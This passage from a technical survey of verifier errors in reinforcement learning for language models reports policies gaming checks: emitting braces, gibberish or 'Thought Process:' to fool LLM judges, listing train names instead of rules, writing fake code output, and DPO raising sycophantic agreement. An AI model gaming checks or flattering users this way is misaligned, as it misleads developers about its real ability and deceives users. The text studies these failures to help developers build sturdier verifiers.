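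In this recipe, the model learns from its own graded solutions only in the last stage, through an online method related to GRPO. The earlier DPO stage, which takes less compute, prepares the model for this by training it on preference pairs of other models' responses. This differs from how Iterative RPO and DPO-VP use preference pairs.

The preference stage can also change behaviour that reasoning benchmarks don't measure. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model whose DPO data combined 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 chose from the responses of 23 open models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the delta-learning pairs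 alone, which are cheaper to label, led to a higher rate than training on the GPT-4.1 pairs alone.

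## Errors in checking an answer against the reference

Even when a developer knows the right answer to a training question, the program that compares it with the model's answer may fail to detect that the two are equivalent, and training then treats a correct solution as a mistake.

### How a program compares two answers

A rule-based verifier for mathematics extracts the final answer from the response, usually from a box the model was instructed to put it in. It then standardizes the text, for instance by removing spaces, and compares the result with the reference answer. Simple verifiers compare characters, while more elaborate ones parse both answers as mathematical expressions and test whether they are equal, sometimes within a numerical tolerance.

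These rules miss many answers that a person would accept at once. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which match only if someone has written a rule to convert units of time. Other equivalences depend on the question. One problem in the paper's data asked for an angle, and a verifier rejected 45° because the reference answer was in radians, π/4. Another had the reference answer $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four things from $n$, and the model had written out the formula $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. Developers can add a rule for each case they notice, but they can't list every case in advance.

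### How often correct answers fail

Huang and colleagues collected 8,000 responses to questions from four mathematics training sets and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the reference. Two people independently judged 1,000 examples and agreed closely with GPT-4o. The team measured the verifier's precision, the share of answers it accepts that are correct, and its recall, the share of correct answers it accepts.

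All three rule-based verifiers tested had an average precision above 99%, so an answer they accepted was almost certainly right. Their recall was lower, and the table shows it in percent for solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. The last column shows recall on a set of general science questions, which the average excludes.

| Verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average | WebInstruct-Verified |
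|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 86 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 92 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 93 | 47 |

The paper's headline figure, an average recall of 86%, is for the VERL verifier, which mostly matches strings. The other two verifiers parse mathematical notation and miss about half as many correct answers. Among the mathematics sets, all three did worst on Skywork-OR1, the hardest. They did much worse on science questions, whose answers take more varied forms.

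Recall was also lower when stronger models wrote the solutions. Math-Verify accepted 92% of the correct answers from two reasoning models and a larger share from two weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only the stronger models solve the hardest questions, whose answers are the most complicated to compare. This suggests that a verifier can become less reliable as the policy learns, although the evidence comes from different models, not from one model at different stages of training.

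Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied rejected answers on a larger scale. They had a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model write four solutions to each of more than 250,000 problems and checked them with Prime Verifier, another rule-based program. It rejected 226,000 responses that had a properly boxed answer. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were correct, and a manual check of 200 found one error. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as over 38% of all responses. The 87,000 make up less than 9% of the more than one million responses, broadly in line with Huang's results.

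The most common cause was ordinary language in one of the answers, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that a verifier's settings also matter a great deal. In one audit it describes, four configurations of popular mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten reference answers that were certain to be equivalent to the originals. One verifier also made the rare opposite error of accepting wrong answers, which it did when they were off by one and the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

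Xu and colleagues also tracked two Qwen models during GRPO training on 5,000 hard questions. On average, Prime Verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of all solutions. Early in training, it marked every solution wrong on 50% of the questions, while the language models did so on only 35%. The policy had therefore solved 30% of the questions on which Prime Verifier gave it no credit. GRPO gets no training signal from a question when all its solutions are marked wrong, so these errors removed the signal from hard questions that the policy could sometimes solve.

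### Correct solutions on the losing side of a pair

In preference training, false negatives can also put a correct solution on the rejected side of a pair. Suppose a verifier rejects 14% of correct solutions at random and accepts no wrong ones, which is close to the average for string matching, and the policy writes eight solutions to a question.

| Correct solutions out of 8 | Correct solutions rejected, on average | Wrong solutions rejected | Share of the expected rejected set that is correct |
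|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 7 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.56 | 4 | 12% |
| 7 | 0.98 | 1 | 49% |
| 8 | 1.12 | 0 | 100% |

About one rejected solution in eight is actually correct when four of the eight solutions are correct, and about half are when seven are correct. DPO then lowers the probability of sound reasoning because of how the solution states its answer. When all eight are correct, there should be no pair, but the verifier rejects at least one of them 70% of the time. GRPO has the same problem. If the verifier rejects only one of eight correct solutions, that solution gets an advantage of −2.65, while each of the others gets 0.38.

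The same error rate therefore mislabels a larger share of the pairs as the policy improves. Under these assumptions, the preferred solution is always correct, so a method such as STaR, which only imitates accepted solutions, would lose some examples but never learn from a mislabelled one.

Real errors cluster by question and format, so they aren't independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a verifier's failures on eight solutions to the same question, although shared difficulty may account for part of it. Clustering can change the kind of damage the errors do. If a verifier rejected every correct solution to 14% of the questions and none to the rest, no pair would have a correct solution as the rejected one, but the policy would learn nothing from those questions. If it rejected answers in degrees and accepted them in radians, the pairs would train the policy to write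 radians, which would do little harm to its mathematics but teach it nothing about solving the problem.

### Using a language model to judge equivalence

A language model can recognize that 180 minutes is 3 hours without a special rule. Huang and colleagues used a language model in a hybrid verifier, which first checks answers with rules and passes only the rejected ones to the model.

The main experiment combined Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, with an open reasoning model of 1.5 billion parameters that had no special training as a judge. On DeepScaleR, the model accepted about half of the correct answers that Math-Verify had rejected, but 30% of the answers it accepted were wrong. Because Math-Verify had already settled most cases, adding the model lowered precision only from 99.5% to 98.6%, while raising recall from 93.5% to 96.8%.

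The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using several verifiers. The first two columns of results are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the last is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

| Verifier during training | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
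| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| With an untrained 1.5B judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| With general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| With R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

On DeepScaleR, the untrained judge raised the average from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%. The gap remained as training continued, so the rule-based verifier's errors did more than delay progress. General-verifier, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that another team fine-tuned to compare answers, did about as well, since its 3.6-point advantage on GPQA-Diamond is only seven questions.

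Xu and colleagues' verifier, TinyV, works in a similar way but uses less compute. Gupta and Joshi report that it added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each step take 6% longer, though its false positive rate is unknown. They also describe a verifier that was far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed test but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

### How policies fooled a judge that had the answer

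Huang and colleagues tried to improve on the untrained judge by fine-tuning the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. The result, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, is in the last row of the table. On answers that the rules had rejected, average precision rose from 68% to 73% and recall from 49% to 62%. These gains should have made it a better source of rewards.

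After about 450 training steps on DeepScaleR, the reward suddenly rose, while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with single characters, such as an opening brace, or with long strings of gibberish, and the verifier accepted these answers. The 55.6 figure comes from the best checkpoint, before the collapse. The same thing happened after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on the science questions, where even the best checkpoint scored below the untrained policy.

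This verifier had weaknesses similar to those of reward models that are given no reference answer, even though its input included the correct answer. The hybrid design gave no protection, because when the rules reject a brace, it goes to the model, which can overrule them. Fine-tuning used ordinary answers from a strong reasoning model, so it probably included few nonsense answers.

Huang and colleagues measured the weakness directly by replacing the answers to 471 problems with 13 kinds of bogus answer. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted empty symbols 29.5% of the time and prefixes, such as a statement that the answer is known to be correct, 35.0% of the time. The untrained version accepted them 23.6% and 21.7% of the time. No policy exploited the untrained version in their runs, even though it was already easy to fool. They suspect that the policies were too weak to find the flaw, in which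 case a stronger policy might find it.

Both of these are generative verifiers, which write out reasoning before giving a verdict. The model continues from text that includes the bogus answer, so a confident phrase in that answer can steer the reasoning and therefore the verdict. A discriminative verifier gives its verdict directly, with no intermediate reasoning to steer. Huang and colleagues also suggest that training a discriminative verifier to choose between correct and incorrect teaches it to ignore style, whereas a model trained to generate whole explanations may pick up accidental associations between style and correctness.

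The test results fit this account. Two versions of the discriminative verifier xVerify accepted at most 1.1% of the bogus answers in any of the six main categories, while general-verifier accepted up to 28.5%. When the team used the larger xVerify in training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout, but this was only one run. The verifiers also came from different teams and were trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing out reasoning.

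Larger verifiers aren't reliably harder to fool either, because they can resist one set of tricks and fail on another. Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger generative model, accepted no more than 1.3% of the answers in the same six categories. But Gupta and Joshi report that other researchers fooled it 66.8% of the time on average with single symbols and generic opening phrases.

Policies have learned such tricks in several other projects. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which 94% of a policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In another project, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Fine-tuning the judge on the known tricks cut the average number of false positives from 655 to 42 and prevented the collapses. Another search then found new tricks that worked on the fine-tuned judge between 9% and 31% of the time.

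### Answers that are harder to compare

Developers have often avoided these problems by choosing questions with short numerical or multiple-choice answers. These answers are easy to check, but they limit what the model practises, and on multiple-choice questions it can sometimes work backwards from the options. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, built the Principia Collection, a training set that covers more difficult forms of answer. The answers to its 248,748 graduate-level problems are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions.

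Rule-based checks can wrongly reject such answers over trivial differences. Math-Verify treated $-4n\mathrm{i}$ and $-4in$ as different because the symbols were in another order and one $i$ was upright. It also rejected a product that used $m$ as its index where the reference answer used $n$. In 168 cases where Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed and two people gave the same verdict, the people sided with o3 94% of the time. The sample contains only disagreements, so the remaining 6% isn't Math-Verify's overall accuracy.

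Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers on two sets of problems. The model averaged 13.31% on eight benchmarks before training.

| Verifier during training | Agreement with people on the 168 cases | Average after DeepScaleR | Average after Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 5.95% | 28.67 | 16.30 |
| General-verifier | 82.74% | 29.93 | 9.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24% | 30.45 | 31.80 |

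The choice of verifier changed the average by less than two points on DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers, but by 22 points on the Principia Collection. General-verifier, which had helped in Huang's experiments, left the policy worse than before training, with accuracy on the 2024 AIME falling from 12.5% to 0.4%. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. However, a 17% disagreement rate is not slight, and such a steep fall fits a policy exploiting false positives better than one learning slowly from noisy rewards. Huang's tests had already shown that general-verifier is easy to fool.

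The best result depended on a much larger model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote the problems, supplied the reference answers and judged the policy's solutions during training. Each reference answer was one that at least five of GPT-OSS-120B's eight attempts agreed on. The benchmarks came from other sources and o3 graded the answers to them, so the gain doesn't simply reflect agreement with GPT-OSS-120B. But the developer needed a strong judge to make these reference answers useful.

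### Random errors

Researchers disagree about how much verifier errors matter, largely because they study different kinds of error. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the solution is correct, as when a verifier reverses one verdict in five at random. Systematic errors depend on features of the question or response, such as its format, so a policy can learn to trigger or avoid them.

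Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, make the case that random errors are tolerable. A correct solution passes with a probability equal to the true positive rate (TPR), which is the same as recall. A wrong one passes with a probability equal to the false positive rate (FPR). The average reward for being correct is therefore larger by

$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}.$$

GRPO compares solutions with one another, so only this difference, $J$, matters. If $J$ is positive, the average update favours correct solutions. If it is zero, the rewards carry no information, and if it is negative, training favours wrong solutions. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, any positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy as perfect rewards. Noise only slows training, which takes roughly twice as many steps at $J=0.5$.

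They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and reversing some of the test results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. The table shows averages over five runs of 1,410 steps each.

| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
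| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The claim that noisy training catches up is still a prediction, because the noisy runs were well behind when training ended. False positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$.

The prediction assumes no KL penalty. With one, the exact solution of the training objective multiplies the initial policy's odds of a correct solution by $e^{J/\beta}$. In the earlier example, with $\beta=0.5$ and a policy that is initially 20% correct, perfect rewards ($J=1$) raise the share of correct solutions to 65%. With $J=0.5$, the share rises only to 40%, however long training lasts.

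Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 small programming problems. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed the test results for a question's whole group of solutions. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the score from training without reversals, and with 30% it was about two points lower. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% reversal allows a loss of up to 2.9 points.

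Reversing the results of a whole group is a mild form of noise. It changes the sign of every advantage, so with a reversal rate of $p$ the average update is $1-2p$ times the clean one, or 60% of it at $p=0.2$. The team also redrew the errors each time a question came up, which let them average out. Reversing the results of individual solutions at a rate of 10% gave a best score of 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups at the same rate, though few of these runs were repeated.

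Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 of clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's reward kept rising. They don't claim that training is robust to persistent errors, so their title fits the results with random noise better than those with the weaker judge.

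### Systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced systematic errors into an otherwise perfect verifier (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums of decimal numbers. The models solved about 20% of these at first and 90% after training with the error-free verifier.

False negatives, where the verifier rejects a correct answer, mostly delayed learning, even in extreme cases. When the verifier rejected every response in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words in a way that misled the language detector. The exception was a verifier that rejected every answer in a subject area, because the policy could not avoid that error by changing its format and got no useful signal in that subject.

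False positives did more harm. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the right one, nearly every solution passed by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving well below the level reached with a clean verifier. When it accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the trigger word was "python" instead, accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the policy had learned to write code and make up its output instead of working through the problem.

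The difference between the two words lies in the behaviour that comes with them. Egashira and colleagues measure it with the conditional advantage,

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y\in S_t}A^{*}(y),$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses containing the trigger $t$, and $A^{*}$ is the advantage each response would get from a perfect verifier. A positive value means that responses with the trigger are better than average, so rewarding them doesn't undo correct reasoning. Common triggers with a negative value led to collapse, while rare ones with a negative value tended to disappear before they mattered.

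The verifier's initial error rate is a poor predictor of how well training goes. One test halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct value. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, probably because the remaining errors pushed the policy towards answers that were consistently too high or too low.

These are artificial errors on a simple task, but the braces and gibberish in Huang's experiments show that policies also find triggers nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error explains most of the apparent conflict. Some disagreement remains even about random noise. They cite one study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards for 40% of questions reversed, against 75.9% with clean rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%.

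Results from Qwen models may understate the harm that noisy rewards do. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. In one of those studies, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems.

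For a developer choosing a verifier, the type of error matters as much as the number of errors. Rule-based checks of mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting correct solutions, which loses training signal but gives the policy little to exploit. A language model recovers some of that signal, but it may accept wrong answers, and the policy can learn to trigger these errors. Test suites for code also tend to err by accepting wrong programs. Training on a fixed batch of pairs limits the risk of exploitation because the policy can't search for such errors during the update, but each new round of sampling gives it another chance to find them.

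Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten was enough to prevent most of the plateau, but preventing collapse required using it for one step in two. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

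## Reward hacking when a fixed check gives the reward

An answer key or a test suite has no learned parameters, so a policy can't exploit it the way it can exploit a reward model, by producing responses unlike the model's training data. Either check can still accept a wrong response, which is enough for reward hacking. A test suite that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time the policy writes it, so the error doesn't average out as random errors can.

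### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a check that worked as designed but still rewarded the wrong thing. They used 1,000 logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and says whether each train goes east or west. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many differently worded rules can be right, so the usual verifier applies the response to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if every direction comes out right, rather than comparing it with a reference rule.

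A response can pass this check by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule. To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car in the puzzle, kept the colours and other properties, and tested the same response again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of old names fails. They counted a response as a shortcut if it passed on the original puzzle and failed on the renamed one.

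OpenAI's GPT-5 mini took 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. (The paper's breakdown by difficulty adds up to 83 at high effort, not 84.) The last two columns of the table show the 250 hardest puzzles, where most of the shortcuts occurred.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Genuine rules, hardest puzzles | Shortcuts, hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 0% |
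| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 84 | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 74% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | under 1% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 0% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 3% |

More reasoning also helped GPT-5 mini find many more genuine rules. But shortcuts grew faster, from none of its accepted responses on the hardest puzzles to about a quarter at medium effort and a third at high effort. The usual verifier would have marked 77% of the hardest puzzles as solved by GPT-5 nano, though the model had found a genuine rule for 3%.

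None of the eight models that Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR took shortcuts, but neither did OLMo-3 7B and 32B, which were trained with it. OLMo-3.1 had more RLVR than OLMo-3 and did take some, which suggests that the length of training matters. The comparison between models with and without RLVR also relies on presumptions about OpenAI's training methods, which are unpublished.

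A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on these puzzles for about 500 steps. The copies differed only in the source of their reward, which was the usual verifier for one and the check with renamed trains for the other. For the copy trained with the usual verifier, scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. Its reward then kept rising while its score on renamed puzzles levelled off, and by the end the two were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. The copy trained with the renamed check never developed a gap. This was one pair of runs on one kind of puzzle, but it shows that a deterministic verifier can cause reward hacking by leaving part of the task unchecked.

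### When wrong answers take over the accepted set

Helff's result raises the question of why wrong responses sometimes gain on correct ones when both earn the same reward. Moya and colleagues answer it for an idealized form of training. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, and let $q$ be the share of accepted responses that are wrong. They assume that the verifier has no false negatives (it accepts every correct response), so the policy is correct with probability $p(1-q)$. A fall in correctness therefore can't come from the verifier rejecting correct responses. The assumption suits incomplete test suites better than rule-based checks of mathematical answers, which mostly err by rejecting correct ones.

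A growing wrong share doesn't always mean that the policy is getting worse. Suppose the verifier accepts half of all responses and 20% of those are wrong, so 40% of all responses are correct. If training raises acceptance to 60% and the wrong share to 30%, correctness rises to 42%. If the wrong share reaches 40% instead, correctness falls to 36%. With dots for rates of change, reward rises while correctness falls whenever

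$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p.$$

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted responses are wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained because the verifier accepts more responses.

To find out when $q$ grows, Moya and colleagues divide responses into three groups: correct, wrong but accepted, and rejected. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the average directions in parameter space that make each group more probable, like $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ in the GRPO formula. Their model of training always moves the parameters in the direction that raises average reward fastest, which is

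$$g=p(1-p)\big[(1-q)\,\bar s_G+q\,\bar s_H-\bar s_N\big].$$

The wrong share grows when a step along $g$ raises the probability of wrong accepted responses by a larger factor than that of correct ones. If $d=\bar s_H-\bar s_G$ is the difference between the two directions, this means that $d\cdot g>0$, and substituting for $g$ gives the growth condition:

$$d\cdot(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\|d\|^2>0.$$

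The first term is positive if learning to favour correct responses over rejected ones helps wrong accepted responses more than correct ones. This could happen if the policy learns a format that both kinds share but that is easier to produce in wrong responses. The term can also be negative, meaning that learning the task counteracts the hack. The second term is never negative. For given directions, it grows with $q$ because wrong responses contribute to the update in proportion to their share of the accepted set, so hacking can make further hacking more likely.

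In the simplest case, there is one response of each kind, and each has its own adjustable score. The wrong response's share of accepted responses then grows exactly when it is already more probable than the correct one. If a policy gives the correct response 20% of the time and the wrong accepted one 10% of the time, the correct one's share grows, and swapping the percentages reverses this. The exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective keeps all accepted responses in their original proportions, so it doesn't favour the more common one.

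In simulations with a simple policy, the change in correctness depended on what share of accepted responses were wrong at first. When that share was 10%, reward and correctness both improved. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

The growth condition can't predict the outcome of a whole run because it describes the policy at one moment, and the directions change as the network learns. The analysis also leaves out sampling noise, the KL penalty and the common Adam optimizer, which adapts the step size for each parameter.

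### Why the training record can't reveal the errors

Moya and colleagues proved that a developer can't tell from the training data alone whether a verifier has accepted wrong responses. Suppose that in one case every response the verifier accepts is correct, and in another some are wrong, but the verifier gives the same verdicts in both. If training starts from the same policy and makes the same random choices, the prompts, responses, rewards, probabilities and gradients are identical at every step. An alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off as often when there are no errors as when there are some.

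Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't show whether any particular one is. So no automatic adjustment based on the record can be guaranteed to reduce wrong responses without also reducing correct ones, because the responses it reduces could be the correct ones and those it leaves alone could be the wrong ones. This applies to a KL penalty too, since it depends on how far the policy has moved, regardless of which accepted responses are right.

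Allowing false negatives doesn't make the record of verdicts more informative, because it only adds possibilities that the record can't distinguish. These proofs rule out guarantees, but some monitors may still be useful. Someone who reads the responses brings knowledge of the task that the verifier's verdicts don't contain. Helff and colleagues could detect shortcuts because they knew that the names of the trains shouldn't matter.

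### Auditing some of the accepted responses

The remedy that Moya and colleagues propose is to audit some accepted responses, meaning to find out by other means whether they are correct. Training then includes a correction that makes the audited errors less probable. Because all responses depend on the same parameters, a direct push against the errors could also suppress correct responses. They avoid this by removing the part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate. If $p_A$ is the probability of the audited errors and $\lambda$ sets the strength, the correction is

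$$u=-\lambda\left(\nabla p_A-\frac{g\cdot\nabla p_A}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right).$$

The correction does not change how fast the acceptance rate is currently growing, so any probability it takes from wrong accepted responses goes to correct accepted ones. If the verifier also rejects some correct responses, total correctness can still fall, because the policy may be producing those responses less often. The full guarantee also requires that audits cover every kind of error the policy makes and that the correction outweigh the pressure from the ordinary reward.

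They tested the method by training Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that began with errors but ended correctly. The team first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% hacks and 40% responses the verifier would reject. After 20 rounds of plain GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the team audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when it audited a quarter of them.

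The experiment made the hack unusually easy to learn, and the true answer was already available for every audit. In real training, audits require people, more extensive tests or a stronger verifier. Audits reduce how often a developer must reliably know whether an answer is correct, but they don't remove that need. The number of audits needed probably depends on the kind of error, as it did in Egashira and colleagues' experiments with occasional perfect checks.

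### Does training create hacking or select it?

Training can reinforce only responses that the policy produces, so in a narrow sense it always selects from existing behaviour. The disagreement is over whether training increases the share of wrong responses among those the verifier accepts or leaves it about the same. In Helff's training run, shortcuts clearly became more common. The strongest evidence that the share stays about the same comes from Zhang (2026). *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* studied errors already present in a widely used test suite rather than planted ones.

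Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short programming tasks from the public MBPP set. Five runs took their reward from the original tests, about three per task, and five took it from a separate set of automatically generated tests, about 105 per task. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang fixed the main comparison and its criterion before seeing the results. The original tests would count as no worse if the loss from using them was reliably below 1.5 percentage points.

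On 292 new tasks, scored with the more extensive tests, the policies trained on those tests were ahead by only 0.20 points. The upper confidence bound was 0.75, which met the criterion. The original tests had nevertheless given 8.37 points more reward during training, so they overstated the policy's performance without measurably changing what it could do.

Some of that extra reward went to programs with real bugs. Across the runs with the original tests, 2,821 programs earned a reward but failed the extensive tests. Zhang examined all of them and found that 47.57% were actually wrong, with a confidence interval from 36% to 60%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, inputs the task didn't allow, or time limits. For two other small models, the shares of such programs that were actually wrong were 45% and 63%.

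Several findings suggest that the policy had these errors from the start:

- Programs that failed the extensive tests made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last.
- The untrained models already made the same errors. Among their programs that passed the original tests, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common as after training for 9 of the 11 most persistent errors.
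- The policy didn't settle on one trick. The task with the most persistent error produced 55 wrong programs, all different.

Zhang also doubled training to 800 steps with the two other models and found no growth in the share of groups whose accepted programs were all wrong, but the test was sensitive enough to be convincing for only one of them. A partial explanation is that GRPO gives a correct and a wrong program the same advantage when both pass in the same group, so the reward doesn't favor either. However, in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the extensive tests, and those programs received all the positive advantage.

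Hacking didn't grow in this experiment, but the experiment covered only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short programs and at most 800 steps. With five runs per version, it also couldn't reliably detect a difference between 0.2 and 1.5 points. It shows that a flawed test suite doesn't always do much harm, but larger models in longer runs have more opportunity to find exploits.

### How widely the same wrong answer passes

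Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggest that the studies disagree because the checking errors in them differ in how many tasks the same wrong answer can pass. A wrong program may pass the tests for only one task, whereas a program that edits the test file may pass on every task.

They tested the idea on a transformer with 101,706 parameters that learned the 64 products of the digits 2 to 9. Only 100 two-digit responses are possible, so they could calculate the exact probability of each one instead of sampling. The verifier always accepted the correct product and one wrong answer per question. The number of questions on which the same wrong answer passed varied between runs, from one to all 64, while the verifier's total number of errors stayed the same.

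Before training, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted responses, averaged over questions. The table shows how many percentage points training added to that share.

| Training method | Wrong answer passes on one question | Wrong answer passes on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient, selected step size | −10 | +3 |
| Exact gradient, three times that step size | −10 | +60 |
| GRPO with sampled responses | −10 | +66 |

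The wrong share rose by only 3 points on average, but the ten runs varied widely. In most of them it stayed below or close to its starting value, and in one it reached 56%. With GRPO and with the larger step size, widely accepted answers clearly became dominant.

How widely a wrong answer passes the check matters because the policy uses the same parameters for all questions. When the check accepts the answer on one question, the update makes it more probable on the others too, and a rejection makes it less probable on all of them. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by giving each question its own copy of the network, and the effect disappeared.

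They derive an approximate threshold for when these shared updates favour the wrong answer over the right one:

$$u_{\text{eff}}>\bar V.$$

Here $\bar V$ is the policy's overall pass rate, and $u_{\text{eff}}$ is the share of the policy's probability of writing the wrong answer that falls on questions where the verifier accepts it, with more weight for questions whose updates strongly affect each other. If $u_{\text{eff}}$ is 0.5, the shared updates favour the wrong answer when the pass rate is 40% and work against it when the pass rate is 60%. A policy can therefore learn a hack early in training and unlearn it later as its pass rate rises. The formula gives only a tendency, because it leaves out other effects of a similar size. At the two largest step sizes, training amplified even wrong answers that the verifier accepted on only one question.

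A KL penalty isn't a reliable defence against reward hacking, because it keeps the mix of accepted answers close to the original. A strong penalty prevented training from suppressing wrong answers that passed the check on only one question, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues' account fits much of the earlier evidence. The errors in Zhang's test suite are specific to each task, which should limit their growth, while listing labels works on all of Helff's puzzles. But each list names different trains, and Li and colleagues measured only identical answers. Nobody has estimated $u_{\text{eff}}$ for a full-sized language model, and Zhang found only that task-specific errors persisted, without showing that training suppressed them. Li and colleagues call their account a hypothesis, and their experiment on a network that answers 64 multiplication questions can't confirm it.

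### Testing a verifier before training

Developers can look for false positives before a policy learns to exploit them. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, borrows fuzzing from software testing, which finds bugs by generating many unusual inputs. The method generates deliberately wrong responses, submits them to both the intended verifier and a stricter one, and collects the cases that only the intended verifier accepts, each of which points to a specific repair.

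Ray first tried this on verifiers with deliberate but realistic bugs. One accepted a mathematical solution if its first number was correct, and let through 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and a stricter comparison of numbers reduced it to zero. The buggy verifier for programs accepted 55 of 100 wrong responses, partly because it gave credit for printing the expected result. Requiring the function to return the right value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero.

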